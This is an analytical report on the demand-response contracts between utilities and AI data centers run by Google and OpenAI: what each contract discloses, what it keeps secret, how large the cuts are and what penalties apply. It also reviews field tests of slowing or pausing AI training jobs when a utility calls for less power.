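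Google has more protection than the word "discretion" might suggest. The contract requires notice and limits interruptions, and Google's commitment is subject to annual review and qualification. Lantrip also mentioned a "compliance on-ramp" in the first year, which presumably means Google faces an easier standard while it learns to cut load when called on. PJM delivery years run from June to May, but the Commission's order omits the year in which peak shaving begins.

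In the emergency program, I&M places the call to Google, but a second outside party, PJM, sets the rules for emergency demand response and judges the condition of the regional grid. If the program follows those rules closely, I&M has less freedom than TVA has under PowerFlex to decide that an emergency exists.

Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) offers other customers an emergency program whose partly public terms give some idea of what such an arrangement involves. In February 2026, I&M's *Legal Notice* (2026) announced changes to align the program with PJM's manual, including tests of whether customers can cut their load and charges for those that fail. A second legal notice, in May, tied the program's credits to prices in PJM's capacity auction. Google's terms may differ, since the two companies negotiated them separately.

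The contract bars Google from joining any other demand-response program during its term. In PJM, firms called curtailment service providers sign up customers and sell their promised cuts to the grid operator. If Google sold the same 50 MW both to such a firm and to I&M, both buyers would count on a reduction that could happen only once. The ban prevents this double-counting and leaves I&M as the only party that can call on Google to cut load at the site under a demand-response program.

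Google receives bill credits for taking part in either program, and its standard charges stay the same. *Regulators Approve Google, I&M Deal Tied To Fort Wayne Data Center* (Burke, 2026) instead described the reward as discounted electric rates. I&M recovers the cost of the credits from its other Indiana customers through a surcharge called the Resource Adequacy Rider. Loveman argued that this was fair because the cuts reduce costs that all of those customers share, but I&M acknowledged that it had not calculated how much the peak-shaving service would save them.

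### The dispute over the size of the cut and the penalty

The Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, intervened in the case and hired Dan Mellinger, an engineer at the consultancy Energy Futures Group. Neither he nor Lantrip wanted the Commission to reject the contract. Mellinger called Google's willingness to commit to several years of coordinated demand response a significant and commendable precedent, and he thought the peak-shaving terms were more robust than those of I&M's existing programs. But he wanted the Commission to attach conditions, and two of his concerns relate to how much control I&M gains.

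The first concern in Mellinger's testimony was that the peak-shaving cut covers only a small percentage of the facility's total load, so the data center still adds substantially to I&M's peak even when it complies with a call. He argued that the cut might not relieve the system much in an extreme event. He also said that I&M had provided no analysis of what would happen if a large new customer failed to curtail when the grid was under stress.

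His remark concerns the peak-shaving service, and Google may have pledged more under the emergency program. Still, a small percentage is far below the half of contracted power that Walsh and colleagues would require before a state recognized a customer as flexible, and even further below the cuts of more than 90% that Johnson and colleagues found necessary in the worst hours in most regions. I&M is covering those hours mainly with generating capacity, some of it Google's.

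Mellinger's other concern was the penalty, which he called modest compared with I&M's exposure to PJM's markets. If Google failed to cut its power use during a system peak, the penalty might recover only part of what the failure cost. He wanted a higher charge for each failed event and proposed two benchmarks, the market price of replacement capacity and the penalties PJM imposes on power plants and other resources that promise capacity and then fail to deliver it.

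He also argued that a program with a single large customer has to be stricter than one with many. His own comparison is confidential, but an invented example shows the logic. If 100 factories each promise to shed 1 MW, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the utility will get 90 MW on average and usually within a few megawatts of that, so it can allow for some failures. A single data center that promises 100 MW and has the same chance of failing also delivers 90 MW on average, but on any given afternoon the utility gets either 100 MW or nothing.

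Loveman replied that the contract's penalty was already adequate. He also called the comparison with PJM's penalties inappropriate, because PJM does not impose them on I&M for the peak-shaving service. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission accepted both points.

Loveman's reply addresses only one of the measures Mellinger used. PJM may well charge I&M no penalty when Google ignores a peak-shaving call, but I&M would still lose the reduction it had hoped for. The Commission approved the program partly because it would lower I&M's capacity and transmission obligations, so a failure to cut load in a peak hour presumably leaves those obligations higher than they would have been. The public did not see the figures needed to judge whether Google's penalty covers that cost. The Commission did, but its order does not compare them.

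The Commission also declined to adopt Mellinger's recommendation to require similar demand-response terms from other large new customers, because the case concerned one utility and one customer. Loveman had warned that future customers might be unable to meet such terms and that imposing them could harm economic development.

The Commission keeps some authority over the contract after approving it, which is more than any state regulator has over TVA's. I&M filed a settlement on its tariff for large customers in late 2024, and the Commission approved it in February 2025. According to AEP (2025), the parties included Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the Citizens Action Coalition. The settlement left special contracts subject to Commission review. Under Indiana law, the Commission may later change the rates and rules in such a contract or revoke its approval. I&M must bring any material amendment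 back for review but only has to file minor ones, such as those that follow from technical changes at PJM.

Revoking approval of Google's special contract would not in itself cut off the data center's electricity, because Google takes its supply under I&M's ordinary industrial tariff. The same is true of ending a PowerFlex agreement. To restrain the data center, the Commission could instead try to impose deeper cuts by rewriting the contract's terms. It would have to find the change necessary and reasonable as a matter of utility regulation, and there is no sign in the case that it has considered doing so.

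### A known customer with secret terms

With TVA, anyone can read the standard contract but TVA won't say who has signed it. In Indiana everybody knows that the customer is Google, and it is the terms that are secret. The material under seal in April 2026 included:

- the size of the customer's load and the length of the contract
- the calculation of the bill credit
- the amount of clean capacity Google will transfer, and the definition of "clean capacity"
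- the amount of demand Google must shed and other details of the demand-response obligations
- Google's performance when called
- the name of the special purpose entity that is the party to the contract

The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, the consumer counselor's office and the Citizens Action Coalition all received full copies, so they could test the deal. But the secrecy kept ratepayers from judging whether the credits they fund are worth what they get, and kept planners at other utilities from learning what a large data center can promise. Mellinger thought an anonymous version of Appendix B could serve as a model for later contracts. Loveman answered that nobody could meaningfully anonymize terms that belonged to a single known customer, which is hard to dispute. He added that disclosure would weaken I&M in future negotiations and help competing utilities. A Google vice president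 of engineering supported the request for secrecy in an affidavit. I&M did release a version of the contract with some further passages restored.

The Commission was not persuaded. Indiana's public records law presumes that government records are open and requires whoever wants to withhold them to justify doing so. Courts read its exceptions narrowly, including the one for trade secrets. The Commission relied on a 2004 case involving Indiana Bell, in which the state's Court of Appeals upheld an earlier Commission order. That order quoted a federal test under which commercial information stays secret only if disclosure would cause its owner substantial competitive harm or make it hard for the agency to obtain similar information in the future.

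The Commission found that I&M's broad claims lacked the detail needed to show that disclosure would substantially harm Google or discourage other customers from signing special contracts. It wrote that general contract terms like these usually do not qualify as trade secrets, because people can often learn them by other means and because publishing them serves competition and regulatory transparency.

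Even so, it did not release them. It had granted preliminary protection in August 2025, with no party objecting, and in April it extended that protection pending further evidence in a separate proceeding, called a subdocket. I&M has the burden of proof, but the material it asked to protect stays confidential in the meantime. Even if I&M loses, the material may not become public immediately, because the Indiana Administrative Code keeps disputed material sealed while an appeal to the full commission is pending.

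The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Weekly Filings Report* (2026) lists an April 30 order opening the subdocket, Cause No. 46276 S1. The next week's report shows that lawyers for I&M entered their appearance on May 6, and those for the consumer counselor and the Citizens Action Coalition on May 7. The weekly reports list no evidence, motion or ruling in the subdocket between then and June 26.

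According to the Citizens Action Coalition's *Citizen Power* (2026), Indiana's governor reacted to an unrelated rate increase in June by making Anthony Swinger chairman of the Commission. Swinger had not taken part in the Google case. David Veleta, who had presided over it, announced that he would resign by the end of August.

The doubts about I&M's secrecy claims had not led to a general policy of disclosure. The Citizens Action Coalition reports that in June the Commission approved a contract between another Indiana utility, NIPSCO, and Amazon for 2,400 MW of data centers, and that its rates and terms will stay secret indefinitely. The coalition, which opposed the deal, had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to examine it. The same month, in a case about a Google data center in Monrovia, Indiana, the coalition was again asking the Commission to disclose basic facts, such as the name of the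 Google affiliate that had signed.

Secrecy also affects whether outsiders can tell if I&M is using its right to call interruptions. Lantrip asked for regular reports on how often and for how many hours I&M had interrupted Google, and what payments it had assessed for each event. I&M agreed to supply the number of calls and the hours, but only confidentially, and refused to do the cost-benefit analysis he wanted. The Commission ordered I&M to file workpapers supporting the demand-response activity, and will consider in the subdocket whether Google's performance should be disclosed. Unless it requires disclosure, people in Fort Wayne will know as little about calls to their data center as people in Memphis do about calls to xAI.

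### What a partial cut leaves running

Even without the exact figures, Mellinger's description is enough to show how little a call of this kind can do to a particular computation. Let L be the power a site draws from the grid before a call, T the part of it that serves a training run, and C the cut the contract requires. If the operator wants to protect the run and has no other source of power, the least the run must lose is

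the larger of 0 and C − (L − T)

L − T is the site's load excluding the training run. The operator can cut all of that load first, so a call affects the run only when the required cut is larger than L − T. The table applies this to the invented 500 MW campus from the first section, assuming that training takes 300 MW, including its share of the cooling.

| Required cut | Share of the site's load | Least the training run must lose | Power left for the run |
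|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 10% | 0 MW | 300 MW |
| 200 MW | 40% | 0 MW | 300 MW |
| 350 MW | 70% | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| 500 MW | 100% | 300 MW | 0 MW |

An operator would rarely go this far to protect a training run. Training is usually the easiest work to postpone, so the operator might well take the whole 50 MW from the run and let it slow down for a few hours. The operator would then be choosing to cut the run's power by a sixth. If the run mattered more that week, because it was close to finishing or a competitor was about to release a model, the operator could take the 50 MW from something else.

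If the contract covered a larger share of the load, the operator would have less choice about what to cut. At 70%, it would have to slow the run whatever it preferred, and at 100% it would have no choice, unless it had its own generators or batteries. To be sure of stopping one job, a utility would therefore need the right to interrupt nearly the whole site, including work it didn't want to disturb. That right would be much more expensive to buy and much harder to justify on reliability grounds.

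If a utility can cut only part of a site's load, that part can become a smaller share as the site grows. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission describes Google's obligation as "specified amounts of interruptible load", which suggests a set number of megawatts to shed. If a site has promised to shed 50 MW and doubles from 500 to 1,000 MW, the share the utility can cut falls from 10% to 5%. AVA Data instead promised to stay below a ceiling, so the amount it must shed during a call grows with every megawatt it adds above its protected demand. Google was still building at Fort Wayne when it signed. The contract or the annual review may raise the amount as the site grows, but those details are also under seal.

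A contract could in principle avoid this problem by naming the part of the load it covers. For example, I&M might have the right to interrupt one separately metered building. If Google trained a model there, I&M could stop the run by interrupting that building, even if it used only a small share of the campus's power. Nothing in the Commission's account of the contract suggests such a term. Google could also easily get around it, because Google would still decide which jobs to place in that building and could move the run elsewhere on the campus before I&M next called for a cut.

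## What the other deals announced since 2025 promise and disclose

The Fort Wayne contract is one of five that make up what Google counts as 1 GW of data-center demand response in the United States. The other four are with TVA, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy in Michigan. Terrell (2026), Google's head of advanced energy, announced the total on March 19 in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*. OpenAI has promised up to 1 GW at a single campus in Georgia. The companies' announcements give the megawatts but generally leave out how much notice the data center gets, how long a cut can last and what happens if the operator ignores a call to cut power.

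### Google's gigawatt

Terrell does not say how much of the gigawatt each of the five utilities can call on. The utilities serve different areas, and each can presumably call only on the data centers it supplies, so no single outside party could call for the whole amount. Some of the capacity doesn't exist yet, because the contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE are meant to get new data centers connected sooner.

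In all five places, Google plans to limit or shift "a portion" of its machine-learning workloads, and it chooses the portion. The term "machine-learning workloads" covers both training and inference, and Terrell does not say which would slow down first.

Google announced the TVA and Indiana agreements together in August 2025. *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* describes them as Google's first agreements to target machine-learning work, after a trial in Omaha. Google's earlier method was to postpone non-urgent tasks, such as processing YouTube videos, which it had done for grid companies in Belgium and Taiwan.

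That announcement contains no terms for TVA. Google may have signed the standard PowerFlex contract or negotiated its own, so its terms may differ from AVA Data's. PowerFlex would allow a partial cut, but it would also allow many other arrangements. Terrell likewise gives no separate terms for Entergy Arkansas or DTE. He does not say whether those utilities can call a cut when they see fit, as TVA can, or have to wait for an emergency.

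Google has said more about the limits of its flexibility. It expects to offer demand response only at certain locations, because services like Search and Maps, and cloud customers in fields such as healthcare, need very high reliability. In a submission to MISO dated February 23, 2026, it called flexibility a finite resource to be used sparingly. MISO's region includes Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE, so the remark is relevant to three of the five contracts.

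One practical argument for Google's position is that postponed jobs still have to run, so a site that postpones a lot of work on Monday can postpone less on Tuesday. But a customer with this concern will bargain for a low annual limit on hours, while the minimum Walsh and colleagues suggest comes to about 175 hours a year. It is not public whether Google has agreed to anything like that with any of the five.

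### A target in Minnesota

Of Google's four contracts outside Indiana, only the one with Minnesota Power has demand-response wording that this report can examine in detail. Minnesota Power's *Petition for Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026) attaches a public copy, with the parts that the companies consider trade secrets blacked out. Harmony Group, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, signed the contract on February 25, two days after the submission to MISO. It provides for 15 years of service to a planned data center in Hermantown, near Duluth.

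One paragraph covers demand response. In it, Google agrees to "work with" the utility to provide an increasing amount of demand response from a specified year, with a target of up to a specified number of MISO Zonal Resource Credits by a later date. Each credit represents one megawatt of accredited capacity. Both dates and the number of credits are redacted.

Google can earn the credits by cutting its own load within "mutually defined operational parameters", by offering an alternative product, program or mechanism that yields the same credits, or by combining the two. The contract leaves the parameters for later, and they would have to specify who calls a cut, on what grounds, with how much notice, for how long and how often. The two companies must work in good faith to agree on a method and its terms by a deadline, which is also redacted. The contract paragraph includes no penalty for missing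 the target or failing to agree, and no payment for success.

The second option means that Google might meet its target without slowing any computers. If Minnesota Power consented, the credits could come from a battery or from generating capacity somewhere else. That may suit the Hermantown data center, which the petition says will support Google Workspace, Search, YouTube and Maps. In 2025, Google named two of those services, Search and Maps, when it explained why a data center's flexibility is limited.

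Minnesota Power nevertheless plans as if it will have the demand response. To serve Google, the utility proposes to add 300 MW of wind power, 400 MW of batteries and an undisclosed amount of demand response, and it counts all three toward its capacity requirement. It estimates that its existing customers would gain $600 million to $800 million over the 15 years, using a model that includes the demand response. The stress tests described in the petition cover higher costs for new power plants and the loss of a tax credit for wind, but not the absence of the demand response. If the companies never agreed on terms, or MISO granted fewer credits than expected, Minnesota Power would have to find that capacity elsewhere, and the estimated gain might shrink. The utility acknowledges in the petition that its capacity figures will change as MISO revises its rules and Google finalizes its plans.

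Minnesota Power sells about 70% of its energy to the iron ore and paper industries, and its tariff already includes a demand-response rider (an optional add-on to the standard rate) for large power customers. The Google paragraph doesn't adopt that rider, though it could have served as a model. Leaving the terms open gives Google time to learn what its workloads at Hermantown can tolerate, which is reasonable for a building that doesn't exist yet. But the hardest bargaining could then come after Minnesota Power has begun lining up wind and batteries for Google, when it would be awkward for the utility to walk away.

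Early public statements matched the contract closely. On March 3, the companies said they would work together to find ways to deploy flexibility, according to Power Magazine's *Google Data Center in Minnesota Would Be Powered by Wind, Energy Storage*. On March 19, Terrell listed the same contract among those that incorporate demand response as a key resource. Google has not explained how it arrived at 1 GW. If that total includes the Minnesota target, some of the capacity is only intended, and no utility can call on it yet.

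State regulators could still ask for more. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission can approve, modify or reject the contract, and it took public comments until August 28, 2026. It also rules on requests for secrecy. Its examples of what a company may withhold include the customer's expected load, construction costs and timelines, and rates that differ from the standard tariff. The examples don't include the size and timing of a demand-response commitment, although a company could argue that these reveal something about the load.

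### OpenAI's contract in Georgia

Georgia Power (2026) announced on July 22 that it had a 25-year agreement to supply about 3,200 MW to a campus OpenAI plans to build in Effingham County, near Savannah. OpenAI agreed to provide up to 1,000 MW of demand response, which the utility called one of the country's largest such commitments at a single facility. According to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), the power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032.

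A 1,000 MW cut would remove 31% of the campus's power at full size, leaving 2,200 MW. That share is much larger than the small percentage Google must shed in Fort Wayne, but smaller than the half that Walsh and colleagues would require. By the previous section's arithmetic, a training run needing up to 2,200 MW could continue at full speed if OpenAI chose to cut only other work.

The earlier phases are harder to assess. If the commitment grows with the campus, a site drawing 1,600 MW would have to shed 500 MW. If OpenAI had to offer the full 1,000 MW from the start, a call could shut down an entire first phase of that size. The wording "up to" fits either arrangement, and it also fits a utility that usually asks for much less.

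It is also unclear who would carry out the cut. Georgia Power's announcement describes OpenAI reducing its own use in times of high demand, but also the utility's "ability to reduce energy delivered" to the facility. WSB-TV reported that the agreement allows Georgia Power to curtail the power delivered to the data center. Most likely, the utility would call for a cut and OpenAI's staff or software would make it, as at most sites. But the wording could also describe a remote switch like the one Idaho Power uses, which would let Georgia Power cut the power without OpenAI's cooperation. To remove 1,000 MW this way and leave 2,200 MW running, Georgia Power would need circuits it could disconnect separately, and OpenAI could decide in advance which machines to put on them.

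Georgia Power mentions grid stability and reliability as grounds for calling a cut, which sounds like a right to call cuts only in emergencies. Other descriptions are broader. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County* refers to periods of peak demand, and OpenAI promised that the campus would "proactively" reduce its consumption before residential customers felt any effect. Georgia Power also expects the arrangement to let it invest in fewer new power plants, which makes most sense if it can call cuts during the ordinary peaks it plans for, as with TVA's capacity interruptions. This is an inference from what the utility hopes to save, and the contract might be narrower.

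OpenAI and Georgia Power have announced the 1,000 MW cut but not how many hours a year it could apply. The hours matter as much as the megawatts. Cutting 1,000 MW for 20 hours a year would reduce the energy the campus could use at full power by 0.07%, while 400 hours would reduce it by 1.4%.

### What Georgia's regulator has on file

The Georgia Public Service Commission received the contract on July 15 and keeps it in the docket of Georgia Power's 2022 rate case. The public version is entirely blacked out. In August, the environmental group NRDC, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy wrote to the Commission, asking its staff to object before the August 14 deadline and to recommend rejecting the contract unless it protected other customers from the cost of serving OpenAI (NRDC, 2026, *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia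 Power*).

The public cannot see any terms the contract sets on notice, duration and remedies, though Georgia's regulator has them. Indiana's regulator at least described Google's programs in its order. The groups wanted Georgia to publish the main terms of all large contracts, including those on curtailment, termination and early exit.

Their letter is mostly about who pays for new power plants. Curtailment terms affect that too, in a way the groups did not raise. By their account, Georgia divides generation costs among customer classes using 12 CP, a method based on each class's demand when the whole system peaks each month. If OpenAI cut 1,000 MW in those twelve hours, its class might be assigned a smaller share of the costs and everybody else a larger one. This would be fair if the cuts saved Georgia Power from building 1,000 MW of generation, but less fair if the utility could call on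 OpenAI only a few times a year and had to build most of the plants anyway. Nobody can judge which case is closer without knowing the hours and the notice period.

Since January 2025, Georgia's public rules have included special terms for new customers of 100 MW or more. Such a customer pays the ordinary tariff charges or a minimum bill, whichever is higher, and if it leaves early it owes the minimum for the rest of its term. These terms protect Georgia Power if a customer takes too little electricity, but they don't penalize a customer for taking too much during a call. Any penalty for that would have to be in the sealed contract.

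The groups also asked the Commission to consider requiring commissioners to vote before the largest contracts could take effect, and suggested a threshold of 500 MW or $1 billion of investment. The OpenAI contract went ahead without the disclosure they wanted. *Georgia Power's supply contract with OpenAI gets regulatory nod* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that the Commission had approved it by August 27.

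OpenAI promised that an independent firm would audit the project every year against its commitments to the community, which include reducing power use before residents are affected, and that the results would be public. If the audit listed each request to cut power, with the amount requested and the amount delivered, people in Effingham County would learn far more than people in Memphis or Fort Wayne can find out about the data centers near them. But the July announcement doesn't define the audit's scope, so the published results could be limited to a statement that OpenAI complied.

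It is not quite settled who will operate the campus. OpenAI is designing and developing it and contracting for the power, but said in July that significant work remained on the financing and the operating model. Data centers can also change owners quickly. NRDC's letter cites Louisiana, where Meta won approval for three gas plants to serve a data center and on the same day sold 80% of its ownership in a data center to a financing company, under an arrangement that lets Meta leave in as little as four years. If OpenAI did something similar in Georgia, its obligation to cut power would need to bind the new owner, and the people running the machines would need instructions on how to meet it.

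### The pledge for OpenAI's later campuses

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI presented Georgia as the model for a national effort in *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*. It committed to developing arrangements with utilities, regulators and policymakers so that its future campuses reduce their demand when the grid is under strain. Unlike the Georgia agreement, which is a signed contract that regulators have approved, the program states what OpenAI intends to negotiate elsewhere. It gives no other utility a right to call a cut until a contract is in place.

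OpenAI plans to agree with utilities on "how much demand can be reduced, how quickly and for how long", according to Geman, and these are the right things to negotiate. The terms will differ by campus, and OpenAI says it will announce the details as it finalizes them. Its disclosure in Georgia is not encouraging, because its public account of a contract approved there in August still focuses mainly on how much demand can be reduced.

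Though it is called national, the pledge is also limited to future campuses that OpenAI develops directly. It excludes computing that OpenAI rents in other companies' data centers. It also excludes OpenAI's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, which the company described in July as already operating at scale and training frontier models, so for now the program adds no new limit on the power available for training there.

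A promise to reduce demand on the grid does not necessarily mean less computing. In an earlier filing with FERC, OpenAI argued that AI data centers could support the grid in an emergency when companies pair them with generation, load flexibility and demand response. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges that flexibility cannot replace investment in new power supply and transmission.

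### The deals side by side

The table labels missing terms in three ways. "Sealed" means a state regulator has the term in a document the public can't read in full. "Not announced" means only that Google's announcements omit the term. "Not yet agreed" means the companies still have to negotiate it. Google chooses which workloads to cut at its own sites under all its deals, while OpenAI has not described how it would choose at Effingham County.

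| Deal | Who calls the cut | Size of the cut | Notice and length | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Indiana Michigan Power | The utility | Sealed | Sealed | A penalty for each failed peak-shaving event, amount sealed |
| Google and TVA | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Google and Entergy Arkansas | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
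| Google and DTE Energy | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Google and Minnesota Power | Not yet agreed | A target, sealed | Not yet agreed | No penalty in the demand-response paragraph |
| OpenAI and Georgia Power | The utility | Up to 1,000 MW of about 3,200 MW | Sealed | Sealed |
| OpenAI's later campuses | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed |

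## Who chooses which computing is shed

When a data center is called on to cut power, somebody has to turn a number of megawatts into instructions for particular machines. The published contracts contain almost nothing about that step. A handful of field tests have been run since 2024, and in most of them the organizers reported who ranked the jobs, how the software cut the power and how the cuts affected training.

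### From a call to the machines

A call to cut power reaches the data center as a few numbers. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes a test in London and lists five: how soon the cut starts, what level of power to reach, how long to stay there, and how fast to come down and go back up. None of the five concerns computing. Emerald AI is a startup whose software, Conductor, sits between the utility and the computers. EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, National Grid runs high-voltage lines in Britain, and Nebius rents out AI chips.

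Suppose the hypothetical 500 MW campus gets a request at two o'clock to cut its power use to 400 MW by four. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo et al., 2026) describes how Conductor handles such a request. Conductor converts it into a power target for the computers, then looks up each running job's chips and priority. In London, it took the priorities from SLURM, a common program for assigning jobs to the machines in a cluster. SLURM already had them because jobs compete for chips every day, even when the grid has enough power.

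Conductor then sorts the jobs into tiers by how long each can be delayed. A model built from earlier measurements predicts how much slowing or pausing each job would reduce power use. The software picks a combination of actions that reaches the target and spares the top tier. Jobs finish and new ones start during the call, so it has to keep measuring and adjusting. When the call ends, it restores power gradually so the postponed work doesn't cause a second peak.

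People make the important choices before a call to cut power arrives, when they assign each job a priority and tell the software how to use those priorities. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of two rules in Phoenix. The "greedy" rule takes power from the most flexible jobs first and disturbs as few jobs as possible, while the "fair" rule spreads the slowdown across jobs in proportion to what each can tolerate. A training run of middling priority might be untouched under the greedy rule but lose some speed under the fair one.

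### Slowing, pausing and moving work

The quickest method is a power cap. The operator sets a limit in watts for each chip, and the chip stays under it by lowering its clock speed. A training run under a cap continues, but more slowly.

Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, measured how much more slowly. The team, all at Emerald AI, made 131 training runs on up to 32 NVIDIA H200 chips, with caps between 200 watts and the chip's full 700. They scored each job with an index:

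power flexibility index = average, over the caps tested, of (share of power saved ÷ share of speed lost)

A job that loses 10% of its power and 5% of its speed scores 2. Every job scored above 1, from 1.10 to 2.67, so all lost proportionally less speed than power. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every word they process. It was 2.10 for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. The medians differ because a power cap slows the chip's arithmetic but hardly affects its memory, so jobs that spend much of their time waiting for memory lose less speed.

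At the dense median, a 30% power cut would slow training by roughly 24%, so a four-hour call would set a run back by a little under an hour, a small loss for a run that lasts weeks. However, the largest job in the study used only 32 chips, while a frontier run uses many thousands. In ordinary synchronized training, every step waits for the slowest chip, so capping a tenth of the chips would slow all of them. It makes more sense to cap them evenly or leave the run alone.

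Pausing saves more power per job. In Phoenix, Conductor had a training job save a checkpoint and then suspended it. It could also restart a job on fewer chips, which needs a checkpoint too. Colangelo and colleagues treated the time spent saving checkpoints as negligible, since calls to cut power are infrequent and training jobs often run for days or weeks. A paused job's chips still draw idle power unless the operator puts them to sleep or switches them off.

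The operator can also hold new jobs in the queue until the call is over, without interrupting running jobs, or send work to another site. Inference is easier to move than a large training run because copies of a finished model can be kept at both sites. Williams and colleagues tried this with two Oracle clusters of 80 NVIDIA H100 chips each, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. During a winter peak on the Virginia utility's system, they capped every chip in Ashburn at 375 watts for three hours. Requests shifted to Chicago automatically, and power use there rose by 3.1 kW. A benchmarking program generated the requests, although the paper's summary refers to live traffic. Real users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin.

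Another method is to change which model answers a query. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) simulates 10,000 H100 chips serving different language models, and varies the share of queries that the operator may send to another model. If this worked at scale, an operator could meet part of a request to cut power by rerouting queries, without cutting back on training.

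### What the field tests did

Google's demonstration with Omaha Public Power District came first and is the least documented. Google reduced the power demand of its machine-learning workloads during three grid events in 2024, which Latitude Media described as emergencies. Google did not announce how many megawatts it cut, how long the reductions lasted or which jobs they affected. One of the three events may have been winter storm Gerri that January, when the city's four thermal power plants went offline in subzero cold. The utility asked its biggest customers, including a Google data center, to use less electricity, according to Google's *Keeping the Lights On*.

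In Google's first demand-response pilots, the utility decided when to send a signal, and Google's algorithms turned it into hour-by-hour instructions, according to an earlier Latitude Media report. Those instructions could pause flexible work or move tasks to data centers on a different grid. If the Omaha demonstration worked the same way, Google alone set the priorities. Without a list of jobs, it's unclear whether Google slowed a training run there.

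The Phoenix test is far better documented. In May 2025, Emerald AI ran it on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips in a commercial Oracle data center, with NVIDIA, EPRI and the utility Salt River Project. Two local utilities' peaks provided the occasions, Arizona Public Service's on May 1 and Salt River Project's on May 3. The utilities set the requirements, which were a 25% cut from the average load, held for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. Emerald AI and its industry partners decided how much each job could lose:

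| Tier | Loss of average speed allowed over 3 to 6 hours | Typical jobs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Inference for waiting users |
| Flex 1 | Up to 10% | Some inference |
| Flex 2 | Up to 25% | Some fine-tuning and inference |
| Flex 3 | Up to 50% | All training of new models, some fine-tuning and inference |

Conductor met both targets and kept every job within its tier. Although the two utilities had asked for the same thing, it used different methods. In the Salt River Project event, it capped chips and paused jobs. In the Arizona Public Service event, it used no caps, but paused some jobs and changed the number of chips that others had. Across the whole trial, the team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, including a re-enactment of a 2020 emergency in California, and reported no broken service promises.

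Under Flex 3, an operator could stop a training job for three hours in a six-hour window and stay within the 50% limit. But the kind of model or task doesn't determine the tier. The test used four mixes of jobs, and inference on the same Llama model could not be cut in three of them but was flexible in the fourth, presumably because the fourth represented batch work that no user was waiting for. The training jobs were models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that the team had set up for the trial, and no company's product depended on finishing them. An AI lab close to the end of a frontier training run could label that run Flex 0.

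The first mix filled 32 machines of eight chips each, with two training jobs on 14 of them, fine-tuning on 12 and inference on six. If all the machines drew the same power, a 25% cut would equal the power of eight machines. Fine-tuning alone used more than that, so an operator with different priorities could have met the same target and left both training jobs running at full speed.

In December 2025, Emerald AI and Nebius tested a 130 kW cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra chips in London for five days. National Grid and EPRI sent 22 calls containing more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met all the targets. (On its website, NVIDIA counts the 200 targets as events.) One surprise call simulated a 2019 lightning strike that cut power to about 1.1 million customers, and the cluster shed 30% of its power within 40 seconds. Other calls were for cuts of 10 to 40% lasting between two and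 ten hours. In a ten-hour test, the top-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed.

Emerald AI and Nebius chose the jobs for the London test, most of which fine-tuned existing models. Conductor ranked the jobs by the priorities in the cluster's scheduler and slowed or delayed the lower-priority ones. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* reports that the cluster was a production system taken out of active service for the test. As a result, no paying customer could object to a job being slowed or delayed.

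| Test | Who set the cut | Who ranked the jobs | What happened to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, 2024 | Not announced | Google, as far as is known | Not announced |
| Phoenix, 2025 | Two local utilities | Emerald AI and industry partners | Slowed or paused |
| Ashburn and Chicago | The test team | Nobody, since all the work was inference | None was running |
| London, 2025 | National Grid and EPRI | The cluster's scheduler, for jobs chosen by Emerald AI and Nebius | Lower-priority fine-tuning slowed or delayed |

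Emerald AI sells the software used in the last three tests and led the papers on them, though utilities and EPRI took part. The tests were also small. OpenAI's commitment in Georgia is more than 7,000 times the size of the entire London cluster, and the Phoenix test used roughly 100 kW of chips. The Phoenix team measured the cut from the chips' power readings. A 25 kW change would hardly have registered on the utility's meter for a large data center.

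Larger trials are under way or planned. The Phoenix and London tests belong to DCFlex, EPRI's program of data-center demonstrations, which also has a Google site in North Carolina, as St. John reported. EPRI Journal (2025) describes both American sites as tests of workload flexibility. In February 2026, EPRI announced six more. It also planned to test nearly 100 MW of flexible AI load in late 2026 at Aurora, a Virginia data center involving Emerald AI, NVIDIA, the landlord Digital Realty and the grid operator PJM. At that size, the data center's operator also has to coordinate cooling with the power going to thousands of chips.

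### When the low-priority work runs out

The tests started with plenty of work that someone had already labeled flexible, but a commercial fleet may have much less. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, examined 185 days of records from the Chinese company Alibaba, covering 155,410 chips in 17 clusters. The records contain no power readings, so Li estimated power from each job's type and how heavily it used the chips. The estimated average for the whole fleet was 55.8 MW, including cooling and other overhead.

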